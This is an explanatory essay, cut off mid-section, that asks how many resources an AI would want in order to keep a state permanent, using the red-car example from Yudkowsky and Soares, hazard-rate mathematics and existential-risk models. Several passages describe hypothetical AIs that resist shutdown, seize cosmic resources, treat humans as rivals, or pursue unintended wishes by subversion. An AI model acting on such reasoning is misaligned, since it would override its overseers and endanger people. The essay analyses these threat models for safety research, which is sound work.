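# Goals about lasting world states and the resources needed to defend them

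## The claim, and the kinds of goal it compares

A lasting-state goal is a goal that a described state of the world come about and then hold forever. Keeping a species alive forever is one example. Such goals interest people who work on AI safety, the study of how advanced AI systems might do harm and how to prevent it, because the work of maintaining a permanent state never ends. Interference is any later event, accidental or deliberate, that would end the state. An agent (a system that picks its actions to bring something about) that wants to prevent interference has a use for defence resources, meaning matter, energy, computation and control over others that make the loss of the state less likely. This raises the questions of how much of these resources the agent would want and whether it would ever have enough.

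Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn against building AI far more capable than people in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the book's online supplement, they answer "probably not" to the question *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* Their smallest example is a superintelligent AI that cares only about painting one particular car red. They argue that even this AI could probably find a way to spend extra energy. It could make extra sure that the car was red and build defences around it so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

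The car is the extreme case of a more general claim. Some wants are satiable. A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but a person with enough oxygen does not stockpile canisters. Other wants, such as the wish to make the world better, have no obvious point of "enough". Yudkowsky and Soares observe that an AI with a thousand satiable wants and one insatiable want is insatiable overall. They list several ways a want can be insatiable, such as lingering doubt about whether the goal has been met. The most relevant here is "one thing the AI wishes to defend until the end of time". They hold that an AI with such a want would prefer to use the universe's resources to gather matter and build defences, if only against distant aliens who might turn up millions of years from now.

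That conclusion concerns the resources left over after the AI has satisfied its other goals. Let total utility be A + 0.001 × B, where A measures everything the AI can fully satisfy with one power station and B measures the safety of the car. Once A reaches its maximum, only B can still raise the total, so its tiny weight no longer matters. The argument therefore holds even if the AI cares only slightly about the car, as long as it has no better use for the extra resources.

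Yudkowsky and Soares also make two arguments that do not depend on the claim about defence. They say that an AI satisfied with a single solar system might still ruin the Earth while acquiring one, or might treat humans as a threat because humans could build a rival. These arguments have little to do with how long a goal lasts.

### Final goals, means and expected utility

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. For the car-painting AI, redness is the final goal and a locked garage is an instrumental one. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, especially survival and resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early statement of it in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which described "drives" that any sufficiently advanced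 AI system would have unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot cannot play chess if it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. Space, time, matter and free energy would also help it, as they would with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that some instrumental values would raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

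Bostrom made the same argument well before the red-car example appeared. He imagined a superintelligence that cares only about what happens inside one small volume of space, such as its home planet. It would still have reasons to harvest resources from the rest of the cosmos: to build computers that work out better uses for the small region, and to build "ever-more robust defenses to safeguard the privileged real estate". His argument depends heavily on expansion taking few resources. Once an agent can build a probe that travels to other stars and copies itself there, one successful launch is enough to reach a large part of the observable universe, so even a marginal gain in safety might justify it. Bostrom thought the expansion might well continue indefinitely despite steeply declining returns. But an agent that can't build such probes may gain too little from expansion to justify the resources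 it takes, and an agent that starts late may find that its rivals already own everything within reach.

Arguments of this sort are easy to overstate, and *Instrumental convergence*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, lists ways to do so. One mistake is to assume that an agent must want resources for their own sake. It can seek them as a means to its goal, just as a traveller buys a plane ticket to get somewhere. Another mistake is to show only that resources would help. If you want to be in San Francisco, a $20,000 plane ticket there is better than staying at home, but a $400 ticket also gets you there. To show that an agent would acquire the resources of other stars to protect a car, one has to show that no plan without them protects the car equally well or better.

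"Better" here means higher in expected utility. A utility function gives every possible history a number, with higher numbers for histories the agent prefers. Agents rarely know which history a plan will lead to, so they multiply each history's utility by its probability under the plan and add up the results to get the plan's expected utility. If a history scores 1 when the car stays red and 0 when it does not, a plan's expected utility is the probability that the car stays red under that plan.

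A maximiser always prefers the plan with the highest expected value, however small the gain. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected value reaches a set threshold. Suppose a lock gives the car a 90% chance of staying red, a guarded garage gives it 99%, and a guarded garage on a planet with no other inhabitants gives it 99.01%. If the utility function counts nothing else, a maximiser chooses the empty planet. A satisficer with a threshold of 95% can accept the guarded garage, but the definition also allows it to accept the empty planet. On another page of the supplement, *Can we just make it lazy?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a satisficer would remain a satisficer.

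Omohundro expected AIs to act as maximisers because of the expected utility theorem of economics, on which an agent that does not act as if it maximised some expected utility is open to exploitation. Somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay for one trip after another and end up where he started. Omohundro thought an AI that inspects its own design would fix such flaws in advance. Bostrom was less convinced, because an agent that does not expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit it loses little by some incoherence and may save effort. Neither argument settles what an agent would maximise. The theorem leaves the content of the utility function open, so an agent that dislikes using energy can be as coherent as one that would burn a galaxy to get a car.

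According to Arbital, a maximiser would use every joule it could get if, for every plan, there were another plan with higher expected utility that used one more joule. The article gives the example of a machine whose goal is to keep a button pressed. For a plan that keeps the button pressed with probability 0.999…, there would be another with a slightly higher probability that consumes one more star. The logic is hard to fault, but the physical world may not meet the condition. The extra star has to raise the overall chance of success after every side effect, including any danger that comes from fetching it.

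### Four readings of "paint the car red"

The condition cannot be checked until the goal has a definite form, and "paint the car red" has several. Let t be the time in years since the earliest moment at which the car could be red. Let r(t) be 1 if the car is red at time t and 0 if it is any other colour. Then four simple utility functions all have some claim to be what the words mean:

- **Once:** U₁ = 1 if r(t) = 1 for at least one t ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.
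- **One year:** U₂ = 1 if r(t) = 1 for every t from 0 to 1, and 0 otherwise.
- **Always:** U₃ = 1 if r(t) = 1 for every t ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.
- **Count:** U₄ = ∫₀^∞ r(t) dt, the total number of years during which the car is red.

U₁ is a one-time goal, which is permanently met once the described event has happened. U₂ is a time-limited goal, which concerns only what happens up to or during a stated period. U₃ is the purest form of a lasting-state goal, with an endless horizon and all-or-nothing scoring. U₄ also has an endless horizon, but its scoring is not all-or-nothing. Scoring the same histories with all four functions shows how they differ.

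| What happens to the car | Once | One year | Always | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never red | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red for six months, then blue for good | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red for 1,000 years, then blue for good | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Red forever, except for one day in year 50 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no limit |
| Red forever | 1 | 1 | 1 | no limit |

An agent with the "once" function gains nothing from a fence around the finished car, because the score is already 1 and nothing later can lower it. Guards are useful under the "one year" function, but only until the year ends.

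The "always" function is stranger than it looks. It puts a car that stays red for a thousand years on a level with a car that nobody ever painted. One blue day in year 50 costs the agent everything, and after that day it has no reason to repaint the car, to guard it, or to care about it in any way. An agent with the "count" function would lose one day out of the total and get out the red paint. Prevention therefore has to compete with repair under "count", while under "always" prevention is all there is. ("Count" has a technical flaw as well: the last two rows both come out infinite, so the function as written cannot rank them. Anyone who wanted to use it would have to put a limit on the years or make later ones count for less.)

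"Always" also shows why the word "satiable" needs care. The goal's utility never exceeds 1, and no history is better than one in which the car is permanently red. But a maximiser still has a use for more resources as long as they can raise the probability of permanent redness, so the bound on utility does not limit the resources it can use.

Ordinary speech does not settle which function applies. A customer who asks a garage to paint her car red would not blame the painter if vandals turned it blue three years later, which suggests she meant "once". She would be annoyed if the paint washed off in the first shower, which suggests something like "one year". She would be alarmed if the painter moved into her driveway with a rifle to guard the paint. People fill in the missing terms from custom, warranties and a sense of what a paint job is worth.

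The same looseness appears throughout the literature. Yudkowsky and Soares describe their AI as focused on "painting a particular car red", which on its face is a one-time goal. They then have it build defences so that nobody can ever change the colour, which makes sense only if the goal is "always" or "count". A one-time goal could explain extra checks that the car is red, but not fortifications. Arbital similarly switches between a button that should stay pressed "as long as possible", a probability that it is pressed, and "probability-years" of pressing. The first and last of these belong with "count", while a bare probability fits "always" better. Neither slip refutes the argument, but the car example, as Yudkowsky and Soares word it, supports their general claim less than it first appears to, because the defences come from a demand for permanence that the words "paint the car red" do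 not contain.

Some definitions do distinguish the cases. In a framework for evaluating AI systems, Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2015) define a task as either transforming the world into a goal state or maintaining a goal state "in light of perturbations". Painting is a task of the first kind and guarding is one of the second. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* uses the word much more narrowly, for a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort, which excludes making as many paperclips as possible.

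Yudkowsky himself had used painted cars years earlier to make nearly the opposite point. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) asks how to build a general AI that paints all cars pink without turning everything it could ever reach into pink-painted cars. He had in mind tasks that an AI could accomplish "once and for all, within a limited space and time". Painting every car on Earth is a far bigger job than painting one, but it is still the safer request if it really does end. The article treats getting an AI to do "just" that as an open research problem.

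The distinction matters for AI systems that already exist. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes that developers grant an AI's unintended wishes when they take little to satisfy, so that the AI has less reason to pursue them by subversion. A high score from an automatic grader is a good candidate because the developer has nothing more to do after awarding it. A wish to have the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) permanently stored is different. The post mentions this wish because developers cannot run repeated honest experiments on it, since in the end they either store the weights or they do not. Permanence adds a further difficulty because the promise has no end date, even if storage costs little this year. Elsewhere, the post counts wishes about the far future among the hard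 ones, because developers have no tight control over what happens then.

### What a history can confirm or refute

Computer scientists faced a version of this problem when they tried to define correctness for programs meant to run forever. An operating system never produces a final answer to check, so the requirements have to cover its whole unending run. In 1977, Leslie Lamport proposed dividing such requirements into safety properties (something bad never happens) and liveness properties (something good eventually happens).

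Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the division precise in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation could satisfy it, so the violation occurs at an identifiable point. A property is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch has some continuation that satisfies it.

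"The car is always red" is a safety property. Seeing the car blue once proves it false, but no number of red years can prove it true, because the car might be blue next year. "The car is red at some time" can be proved true by seeing the car red once, but no number of blue years can prove it false, because somebody might still paint the car red. "The car is red throughout this year" differs from both because a record of the car's color up to the end of the year will show whether it is true.

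*A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) classifies properties more finely, by how often the good thing has to occur: always (safety), at least once (guarantee), infinitely many times (recurrence), or continuously from some point on (persistence). The one-year goal is both a safety property and a guarantee property, since a finite record can either refute or confirm it. Spot, a software library for temporal logic formulas, puts properties that are both in a separate class at the bottom of the hierarchy.

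Persistence is a weaker requirement than "always". It allows the car to turn blue any number of times, provided that it eventually turns red and stays red. No finite record can confirm or refute this. An agent with a persistence goal would keep repainting the car red whenever it turned blue, whereas an agent with the "always" function would give up after the first time.

Lasting-state goals usually begin with some work, because the desired state doesn't hold yet. Suppose an AI is given a blue car and the goal "make the car red and never let it be anything else again". Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and this goal splits into those two parts. The liveness part is that the car becomes red at some time, and the safety part is that it stays red from then on. Once the car has been painted, the liveness part is complete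 and the AI only has to defend the car's colour.

Manna and Pnueli also showed that the complement of a safety property is always a guarantee property. For example, "always red" fails exactly when "at some time not red" comes true. So anyone who wants to end the state has a one-time goal, which a vandal can achieve even after failing every year for a thousand years. The guardian, meaning the agent or the successor it leaves behind to keep the state in place, can never complete its goal with a single success.

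This logic doesn't determine how many resources a goal requires. Many "always" goals need no defending. For example, an agent that wants nothing ever to travel faster than light probably doesn't have to do anything, because physics already prevents it. A one-time goal can also require enormous resources, as reaching another galaxy would. The logic shows only that a lasting-state goal stays open, however long it has been met. Whether an agent should use resources on an open goal depends on what could still go wrong and how much it would take to prevent it.

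### Three questions inside the claim

We can calculate that using two quantities. The hazard rate is the chance that the state is lost in a given year, if it has lasted until then. Upkeep is the amount of resources the guardian must use each year to maintain the state and its defences when nobody attacks them, including new paint, roof repairs and power for the alarm. With these quantities, we can split the claim that a lasting-state goal makes an agent want the universe's remaining resources into three questions, which may have different answers.

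The need for resources would end if, past some level of defence, more resources no longer lowered the hazard rate, or if gathering and running them created as much risk as they removed. It could also end because nothing is left to take. Bostrom notes that the expansion of the universe will eventually carry remote regions out of reach, so even a guardian that takes everything it can has a finite stock.

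Goals of this kind can differ in how fast their need for resources grows. The sufficient condition in Arbital requires only that one more joule always help a little, and doesn't specify how much. Suppose a guardian begins with a 0.999 chance of keeping the car red forever and wants to reach nine nines, 0.999999999. If every further nine takes one star, it needs six stars. If the first further nine takes one star and each one after that takes ten times as many as the one before, it needs 111,111. More resources always help in both cases, but the difference would matter a great deal to the guardian's neighbours.

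An agent may have a reason to acquire something without deciding to acquire it. A maximiser with no other use for a star would take it for the smallest gain in safety. A satisficer might not, and neither might an agent whose utility function penalises the energy it uses or the disturbance it causes. All of this applies only if an AI system ends up with an "always" or "count" goal, and the person who gave it the job may only have wanted a red car.

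## How the risk of losing the state adds up, and what it costs to hold down

Suppose a guardian's defences leave a 1% chance each year that somebody paints the car blue. The car has a 99% chance of getting through the first year and a 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, chance of getting through the first two. Its chance of getting through 100 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and its chance of getting through 1,000 years is about 0.004%. A 1% yearly risk would be good protection for most cars, but a guardian that has to protect the car's colour forever is nearly certain to fail eventually if the risk stays at that level.

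The hazard rate can also change from year to year. If h_t is the hazard rate in year t, the chance that the state lasts T years is

S_T = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T).

The chance of lasting forever is the value that S_T approaches as T grows without end.

### When the chance of lasting forever is above zero

That limit is above zero exactly when every h_t is below 1 and the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … is finite.

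The sum has to be finite because S_T would otherwise tend to zero. Each yearly factor 1 − h is at most e^(−h), so their product, S_T, is at most e^(−(h₁ + … + h_T)), which tends to zero if the sum grows without limit.

If the yearly hazards have a finite sum, the state has some chance of lasting forever, because after some year the remaining hazards add up to less than one half. The chance of a loss after that year can't exceed their sum, so a state that gets that far has a better than even chance of lasting forever. The chance of getting that far is above zero, since only finitely many years come before it and each leaves some chance of survival.

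In continuous time, the hazard becomes a rate at each instant and the sum becomes an integral. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives the standard form of the survival function, S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ α(τ) dτ), where α is the hazard rate. The paper also lists as a property that S(t) tends to zero as t grows. That suits machine parts and patients, but it rules out the possibility an agent defending a state hopes for, that the state is never lost.

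Even if a hazard falls towards zero, it may fall too slowly for the state to have any chance of lasting forever. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) considers hazards of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of surviving the first n of them is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which simplifies to 1/(n + 1). This approaches zero as n grows, so the state eventually fails with probability 1.

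*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) shows that hazards that shrink roughly like 1/n add up to infinity, but hazards that shrink like 1/n^(1+ε) have a finite sum for any ε above zero, however small. Eubanks measures the total in "years at risk", the number of years at the first year's risk that would be as dangerous as the whole infinite future. If the hazard shrinks like 1/n², the total is 1.64 years. A state with a 99% chance of surviving its first year then has a chance of about 0.99^1.64, or 98%, of surviving forever.

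### Three ways defences might lower the hazard

To include resources, which we have left out so far, we need to know how the hazard depends on R, the number of units of defence resources that the guardian holds in a given year. A unit might be a guard, a power station or a star. The examples below all assume a hazard of 1% a year with no defences, and their numbers are illustrative rather than estimates of any real threat.

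In the halving case, each unit cuts the hazard in half, so the hazard is 1% × 2^(−R). This would happen if every threat had to pass a series of barriers, each of which independently stopped half of what reached it. In the reciprocal case, the hazard is 1%/(1 + R). The first unit halves it, but the next halving takes two more units, the one after that takes four, and so on. In the floor case, the hazard is 0.01% + 1% × 2^(−R). The defences work as well as in the halving case, except that they can't reduce a remaining hazard of one in 10,000 a year.

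To have a 90% chance of lasting 100 years, a guardian needs enough units to bring the yearly hazard down to about 0.105%. For the same chance of lasting a million years, it needs enough to bring the hazard down to about one in 9.5 million.

| Years to last, with a 90% chance | Halving | Reciprocal | Floor of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.25 units | 8.5 units | 3.4 units |
| 10,000 | 9.9 units | 950 units | impossible |
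| 1 million | 16.5 units | 95,000 units | impossible |
| 1 trillion | 36.5 units | 95 billion units | impossible |

A million years is 10,000 times as long as a century. Defending the state for a million years instead of a century takes about 13 more units of resources in the halving case, but roughly 10,000 times as many units in the reciprocal case. With resources fixed at 100 units, the state has a 90% chance of lasting about 10³¹ years in the halving case and about 1,060 years in the reciprocal case.

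With a floor on the risk, adding resources soon stops helping much. Five units give a 96.0% chance of lasting a century, ten give 98.9%, and an infinite number would give 99.0%. No amount of resources can give a 90% chance of lasting longer than about 1,050 years. A guardian in this position would do better to look for a new kind of defence that lowers the floor than to build more of the old kind.

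The halving and reciprocal cases differ only in the resources needed for each further halving of the risk, which stay constant in the first case and double each time in the second. Intermediate cases are also possible. For example, if reaching k halvings took k² units of resources, a 90% chance of keeping the state would take about 11 units for a century and about 273 for a million years.

A recent model of AI risk shows why the choice of unit matters. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) describes an AI company that divides its computing power between making its models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies all later hazards by e^(−S). Adding log 2 (about 0.69) to the stock therefore halves every hazard from then on. This is the halving case if resources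 are measured in knowledge. But the company needs computing power to produce knowledge, and the returns diminish. Doubling safety's share of computing power from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Anyone who claims that a guardian could keep halving its risk with the same amount of resources each time therefore has to specify which resource they mean.

Gan's results also show why it helps to think in hazards rather than probabilities. In the main scenario, which rests on assumed risk levels, extra safety spending cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, a reduction of about a third. The cumulative hazard, which is minus the natural logarithm of the chance of survival, falls by about half, from 1.39 to 0.71. In a milder scenario, the same policy cuts the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, which also reduces the cumulative hazard by about half. Gan's baseline counts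 danger only while the company is developing its most advanced systems, a period of 18 months at full speed, so it doesn't address whether a state can last forever.

### Defences for an endless period

If a fixed level of defence leaves a constant hazard above zero, the state will eventually be lost, because the hazard adds up without limit. The state has a real chance of lasting forever only if the defences keep growing or the threats die out.

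In the halving case, the guardian's resources can grow extremely slowly. If it holds 2 × log₂(t) units in year t, the hazard that year is 1%/t², and the state has about a 98% chance of lasting forever. The guardian then needs 13 units in year 100, 40 in year one million and 80 in year one trillion. If a 90% chance is enough, it can hold 1.1 × log₂(t) units instead, which is only 22 in year one million.

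It can't go as low as log₂(t), though. The hazard would then be 1%/t, and those hazards add up to infinity, so the state would eventually be lost. The chance of survival would still be 87% after a million years and about 10% after 10¹⁰⁰ years. An agent with the "always" function regards this plan as worthless and the slightly stronger one as excellent, although nobody could tell the two apart over any period that matters in practice.

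In the reciprocal case, the guardian would have to hold about t² units in year t to get the same 98%, which is a trillion units in year one million. Resources only need to grow slightly faster than time for the state to have a chance of lasting forever. With t^1.1 units, that chance is about 90%, and the guardian would need about four million units in year one million. That is still about 180,000 times what the halving case needs for the same 90%.

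So after a million years, an "open-ended" need for resources may mean forty guards or a trillion. The "tiny increments of confidence" that Yudkowsky and Soares describe in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* never run out in the halving and reciprocal cases. But the mathematics doesn't show that good protection over a very long time must take a galaxy, because that depends on the resources needed for each halving of the risk. Whether an agent would keep pursuing the increments after they had become absurdly small depends on how it makes decisions.

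In *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) work out a concrete version of the halving case, in which a being or a file keeps copies of itself in different places and replaces any that are destroyed. If each copy has an independent chance µ of being destroyed in each period, the chance of losing all N at once is µ^N. Sandberg and Armstrong prove that a number of copies proportional to the logarithm of time gives a nonzero chance of lasting forever, if the constant of proportionality is large enough. There is no slowest schedule that works, because the owner can always delay the next copy by one more period and only slightly reduce the chance of survival. They conclude that "a drastic reduction in long-term risk does not necessarily require enormous resources".

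Eubanks gives the example of someone who stores data on unreliable hard drives, each with a 50% chance of failing in any year. The owner starts with one drive, and each year replaces any that failed and adds one more. The data then have a 29% chance of surviving forever. Most of the risk comes in the first few years, when there are few drives.

Both examples work only if a copy counts as the original. Eubanks contrasts data with an original oil painting, which is lost if someone burns it, even if copies exist. The red car is like the painting if the goal is about one particular car. A guardian could copy the guards, the paint factory and itself, but they would all protect one object in one place, so a single event could still end the state. Copies help more when the goal is about a kind of thing, such as the survival of a species.

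Physics also limits growth. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that because nothing travels faster than light, the number of copies can grow no faster than the cube of time. That rate would be enough for the reciprocal case for a while, but the guardian would eventually run out of reachable material, and matter may not stay stable enough to store anything. Once the number of copies stops growing, the hazard stops falling, and permanence fails in the halving case as well as the reciprocal one.

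Defences also need resources for upkeep, regardless of how the hazard responds to R. Even a single guard robot that draws a kilowatt would need unlimited energy to run forever. A guardian could therefore want few defences but an enormous store of fuel.

All of these schedules assume that the threat stays the same. If it fades fast enough by itself, the guardian may need nothing. Sandberg and Armstrong show that if the risk to a single copy shrinks faster than 1/t, that copy has a chance of lasting forever. If the threat grows, survival depends on whether the defences improve faster. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner study this for civilisation as a whole in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). In one example, they multiply a danger that grows as (1 + t)^k by a protective factor that shrinks as (1 + t)^(−2). The total hazard is finite if k is below 1, so survival is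 possible, but it is infinite if k is above 1, which makes the probability of survival zero. With k = 1/2, the total is 2 and the chance of lasting forever is e^(−2), or about 14%.

The amount of resources needed to halve the risk matters even more when threats grow. Suppose the danger to the car doubles every century. In the halving case, the guardian can cancel this by adding one unit per century to its schedule. In the reciprocal case, it has to double its resources every century, which it can't keep up for long because the speed of light limits how fast it can expand.

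### What a floor does to the goal

If the hazard can never fall below some fixed level above zero, every plan has zero probability of keeping the car red forever. Such a floor may well exist. Sandberg and Armstrong observe that there is always some chance that a random physical fluctuation will destroy a finite being, whatever its technology.

For an agent with the "always" function, building a fortress, fitting a padlock and doing nothing therefore all have an expected utility of zero. If the agent is a maximiser with no other goal, it has no reason to prefer one plan over another, and so no reason to gather resources. A floor on the risk removes that reason completely only for this goal, the strictest demand for permanence.

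A goal of lasting as long as possible gives more sensible results. If the hazard is a constant h, the average number of full years before the first loss is (1 − h)/h. With the 0.01% floor, that average is about 98 years with no defences. Five units raise it to about 2,400 years, ten to about 9,100 and twenty to about 9,998. No amount of resources can raise it above 9,999. The agent therefore has a strong reason to acquire the first ten units but very little reason to acquire more than twenty.

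But the "always" agent is indifferent only if it is completely certain that a floor exists. If it gives a 1% probability to the halving case without a floor, the schedule of 2 × log₂(t) units has an expected utility of about 0.0098, while doing nothing still has zero. The agent would then behave exactly as if the floor did not exist, because every plan scores zero in the worlds with a floor. It is hard to see how an agent could become certain that no future discovery would ever remove the floor.

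Another possible solution is to stop treating all of these probabilities as zero. Ord suggests a theory with infinitesimal probabilities, which are above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. He proposes taking the formula for the probability of surviving until time t and evaluating it at an infinite time, ω. A radioactive atom with decay rate λ would then have a chance of e^(−λ(ω − t₀)) of never decaying, where t₀ is the starting time. An atom that decays more slowly would have a larger chance, though both would be infinitesimal. An agent that compared plans this way would again prefer the fortress to the padlock. Ord offers this as a direction for further work. The exact values depend on the choice of starting point and unit for time, but many comparisons between them do not.

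### What the result assumes

Multiplying yearly chances doesn't require the years to be independent, as long as each h_t means the chance of loss in year t given everything that has happened to a state that survived until then. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) states the condition in this form for AI agents that work over many steps and must keep obeying a safety rule. If the conditional chances of breaking the rule have lower limits that add up to infinity, the agent will almost surely break it eventually. The paper counts opportunities to break the rule, not turns of a conversation. The risk to the car likewise depends on how often somebody gets near it with a paintbrush, and locking it in a vault helps mainly by making those occasions rare.

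The halving case depends on the defences being independent. If ten barriers each stop half of all threats independently, only one threat in 1,024 gets through. Now suppose that all the barriers share an alarm system, and that for each threat there is a 1% chance that a fault in the system opens them all. At least one threat in 100 will then get through, however many barriers the guardian adds. A shared weakness like this turns the halving case into the floor case. Sandberg and Armstrong think that such common dangers would dominate in practice, and that beyond some point making more copies brings no advantage.

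The calculations also take the hazards as known. Suppose the true hazard is constant, but the guardian can't tell whether it is 0% or 2% a year and considers the two equally likely. The average is 1%, as in the first example, but the chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 50% rather than 0.004%. Almost all of that chance comes from the possibility that the hazard is 0%. Over long periods, the chance of survival depends far more on the most favourable possibilities than on the average hazard.

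A guardian would also struggle to measure the hazard by waiting to see whether the state is lost. A state with a 3% annual hazard still has nearly a 5% chance of surviving a century, so a century without a loss couldn't show that the hazard was as low as one in 9.5 million a year. The guardian would have to rely on engineering and theory, and any remaining doubt about those would be a reason to build more defenses.

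These figures are for one state. If the goal requires 1,000 cars to stay red, and each faces its own 1% hazard, the hazards roughly add together when they are small. To keep the same overall chance of success as with one car, the guardian must make the hazard for each car 1,000 times lower. That takes about ten more halvings per car, which require few resources in one case and a prohibitive amount in the other.

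### The same mathematics in work on human extinction

The most developed use of these formulas concerns existential risk, which Ord defines in his book *The Precipice* (2020) as a risk "that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Here humanity guards itself. According to passages from the book quoted in the forum post *What is existential security*, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average if the risk stayed at 1% per century, which is about 5% of the time it has survived so far. If the risk fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be about 90.46%. Ord describes the total risk as a "risk budget" that all future generations must share.

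In Ord's example, the hazard halves about every 660 years, much faster than permanence requires. Sustaining this decline might not take growing effort. Ord argues that some measures, such as better institutions, lower the risk in many centuries at once, and that the supply of dangerous new technologies may run out.

According to a correction in the post, which applies equally to a guardian, the risk need not keep falling if the stars will die in a trillion years anyway. A constant hazard of one in 100 trillion per year would add up to only about 1% over that period. "Forever" can therefore mean a very long fixed period, in which case the trillion-year row of the table applies.

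Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether economic growth would reduce the hazard. In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology. If progress stopped, the hazard would stay at its present level forever, so a catastrophe would eventually be certain unless that level is already zero. They leave natural disasters out of the model and cite an estimate that the hazard these pose to humanity is below one in 870,000 per year. If the natural hazard is above zero and technology can't reduce it, the total hazard can't fall below it.

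A planner can then trade consumption for safety. The hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology, x is the fraction of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, and β is greater than α, so the hazard rises with technology and falls as people give up consumption. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and their future more, so they choose to give up more for safety. The hazard can first rise and then fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve, and it can fall fast enough that its sum over time is finite.

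Because A keeps growing, the hazard can approach zero only if x does too. A society that survives in this model therefore gives up a share of its potential consumption for safety that rises towards 100%, though it can still grow richer in absolute terms because β is greater than α. This is closer to an AI that puts everything into defence than to the forty guards of the halving case. In the revised version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) claim that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

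An earlier model by Aschenbrenner alone made the hazard proportional to C^ε × H^(−β), where C is the output of consumption goods and H is the output of safety goods. With consumption fixed, this resembles the reciprocal case, because each halving of the hazard takes a larger addition to H than the last. An economy that grows exponentially can supply those additions. But Aschenbrenner warned in the paper's abstract that catastrophe may be impossible to avoid if the returns to research diminish rapidly and growth itself adds a great deal of risk. A commenter on the forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suggested, without having checked explicitly, that the optimistic conclusion comes mainly from assuming that safety research lowers risk exponentially and fast. If that is right, the model, like the guardian's budget, depends on how quickly effort halves the hazard.

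The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough. *High risk, low reward* starts from a model with a constant risk r per century, in which the expected value of the future is (1 − r)/r times the value of one century. (This is the formula for the average number of years before a loss, with centuries in place of years.) At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. For it to be worth vastly more, the risk has to fall very low, and soon. If a dangerous period with a 20% risk per century lasts two centuries, humanity has a 64% chance of reaching safety. If it lasts fifty, the chance is about 0.0014%, and even perfect security afterwards can't make up for that. The same arithmetic applies to a guardian. If the yearly risks add up to a finite total, the state can last forever, but the risks in the early years largely determine how likely that is.

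Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for expecting safety soon, according to a forum *Summary* of his paper. He objects that Aschenbrenner's model ties the danger to consumption, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. In the later model the danger does rise with technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers the criticism they received. That seems right about the form of the model, but it's still unclear whether real safety spending works as well as the formula assumes. They illustrate that assumption but don't measure it.

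Thorstad (2023) calculates in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years requires the risk per century to be as low as about 1.6 in a million, though his formula gives about 1.8. The paper also criticises estimates that ignore background risk. A programme against engineered diseases can't lower the risk from nuclear war or other dangers, so it can't bring the total risk below that level. Under the most favourable assumptions about how common biological catastrophes are, an earlier estimate put the cost of such a programme at between $0.125 and $5 per year of life saved. With a total risk of 20% per century, Thorstad's corrected figure is $50 to $200.

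One reply to Thorstad is that we are uncertain about the hazards. The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests that we could reasonably give a 5% or 10% probability that something, perhaps a benevolent superintelligent AI or the settlement of space, will secure humanity's survival for good. Over a long enough period, that possibility would account for most of the expected value, just as the chance of a 0% hazard accounted for nearly all of the car's chance of long-term survival. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, extends the constant-risk model to risks that vary over time and to protective measures whose effects last for different lengths of time, so that people can see how much their conclusions depend on these assumptions.

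Part of Thorstad's case applies to humans more than to machines. He argues that people alive today have little control over the risk a million centuries from now, because the institutions they create are unlikely to last that long. An AI guardian might still be there, adding its forty or its trillion units, but its plan works only if it, or whatever replaces it, still has the goal of keeping the car red.

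## Decay, accidents and changes in the guardian

A guardian can lose the red car even if nobody attacks it. Sunlight can fade the paint, damp can rust the metal, a landslide can crush the garage, or the guardian can come to want something else. None of these threats adapts to the defences. A method that keeps out rust this year should also work next year, so the resources the guardian needs depend mainly on how much it takes to set up the protection and how much the protection then uses up.

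### Upkeep and finite energy

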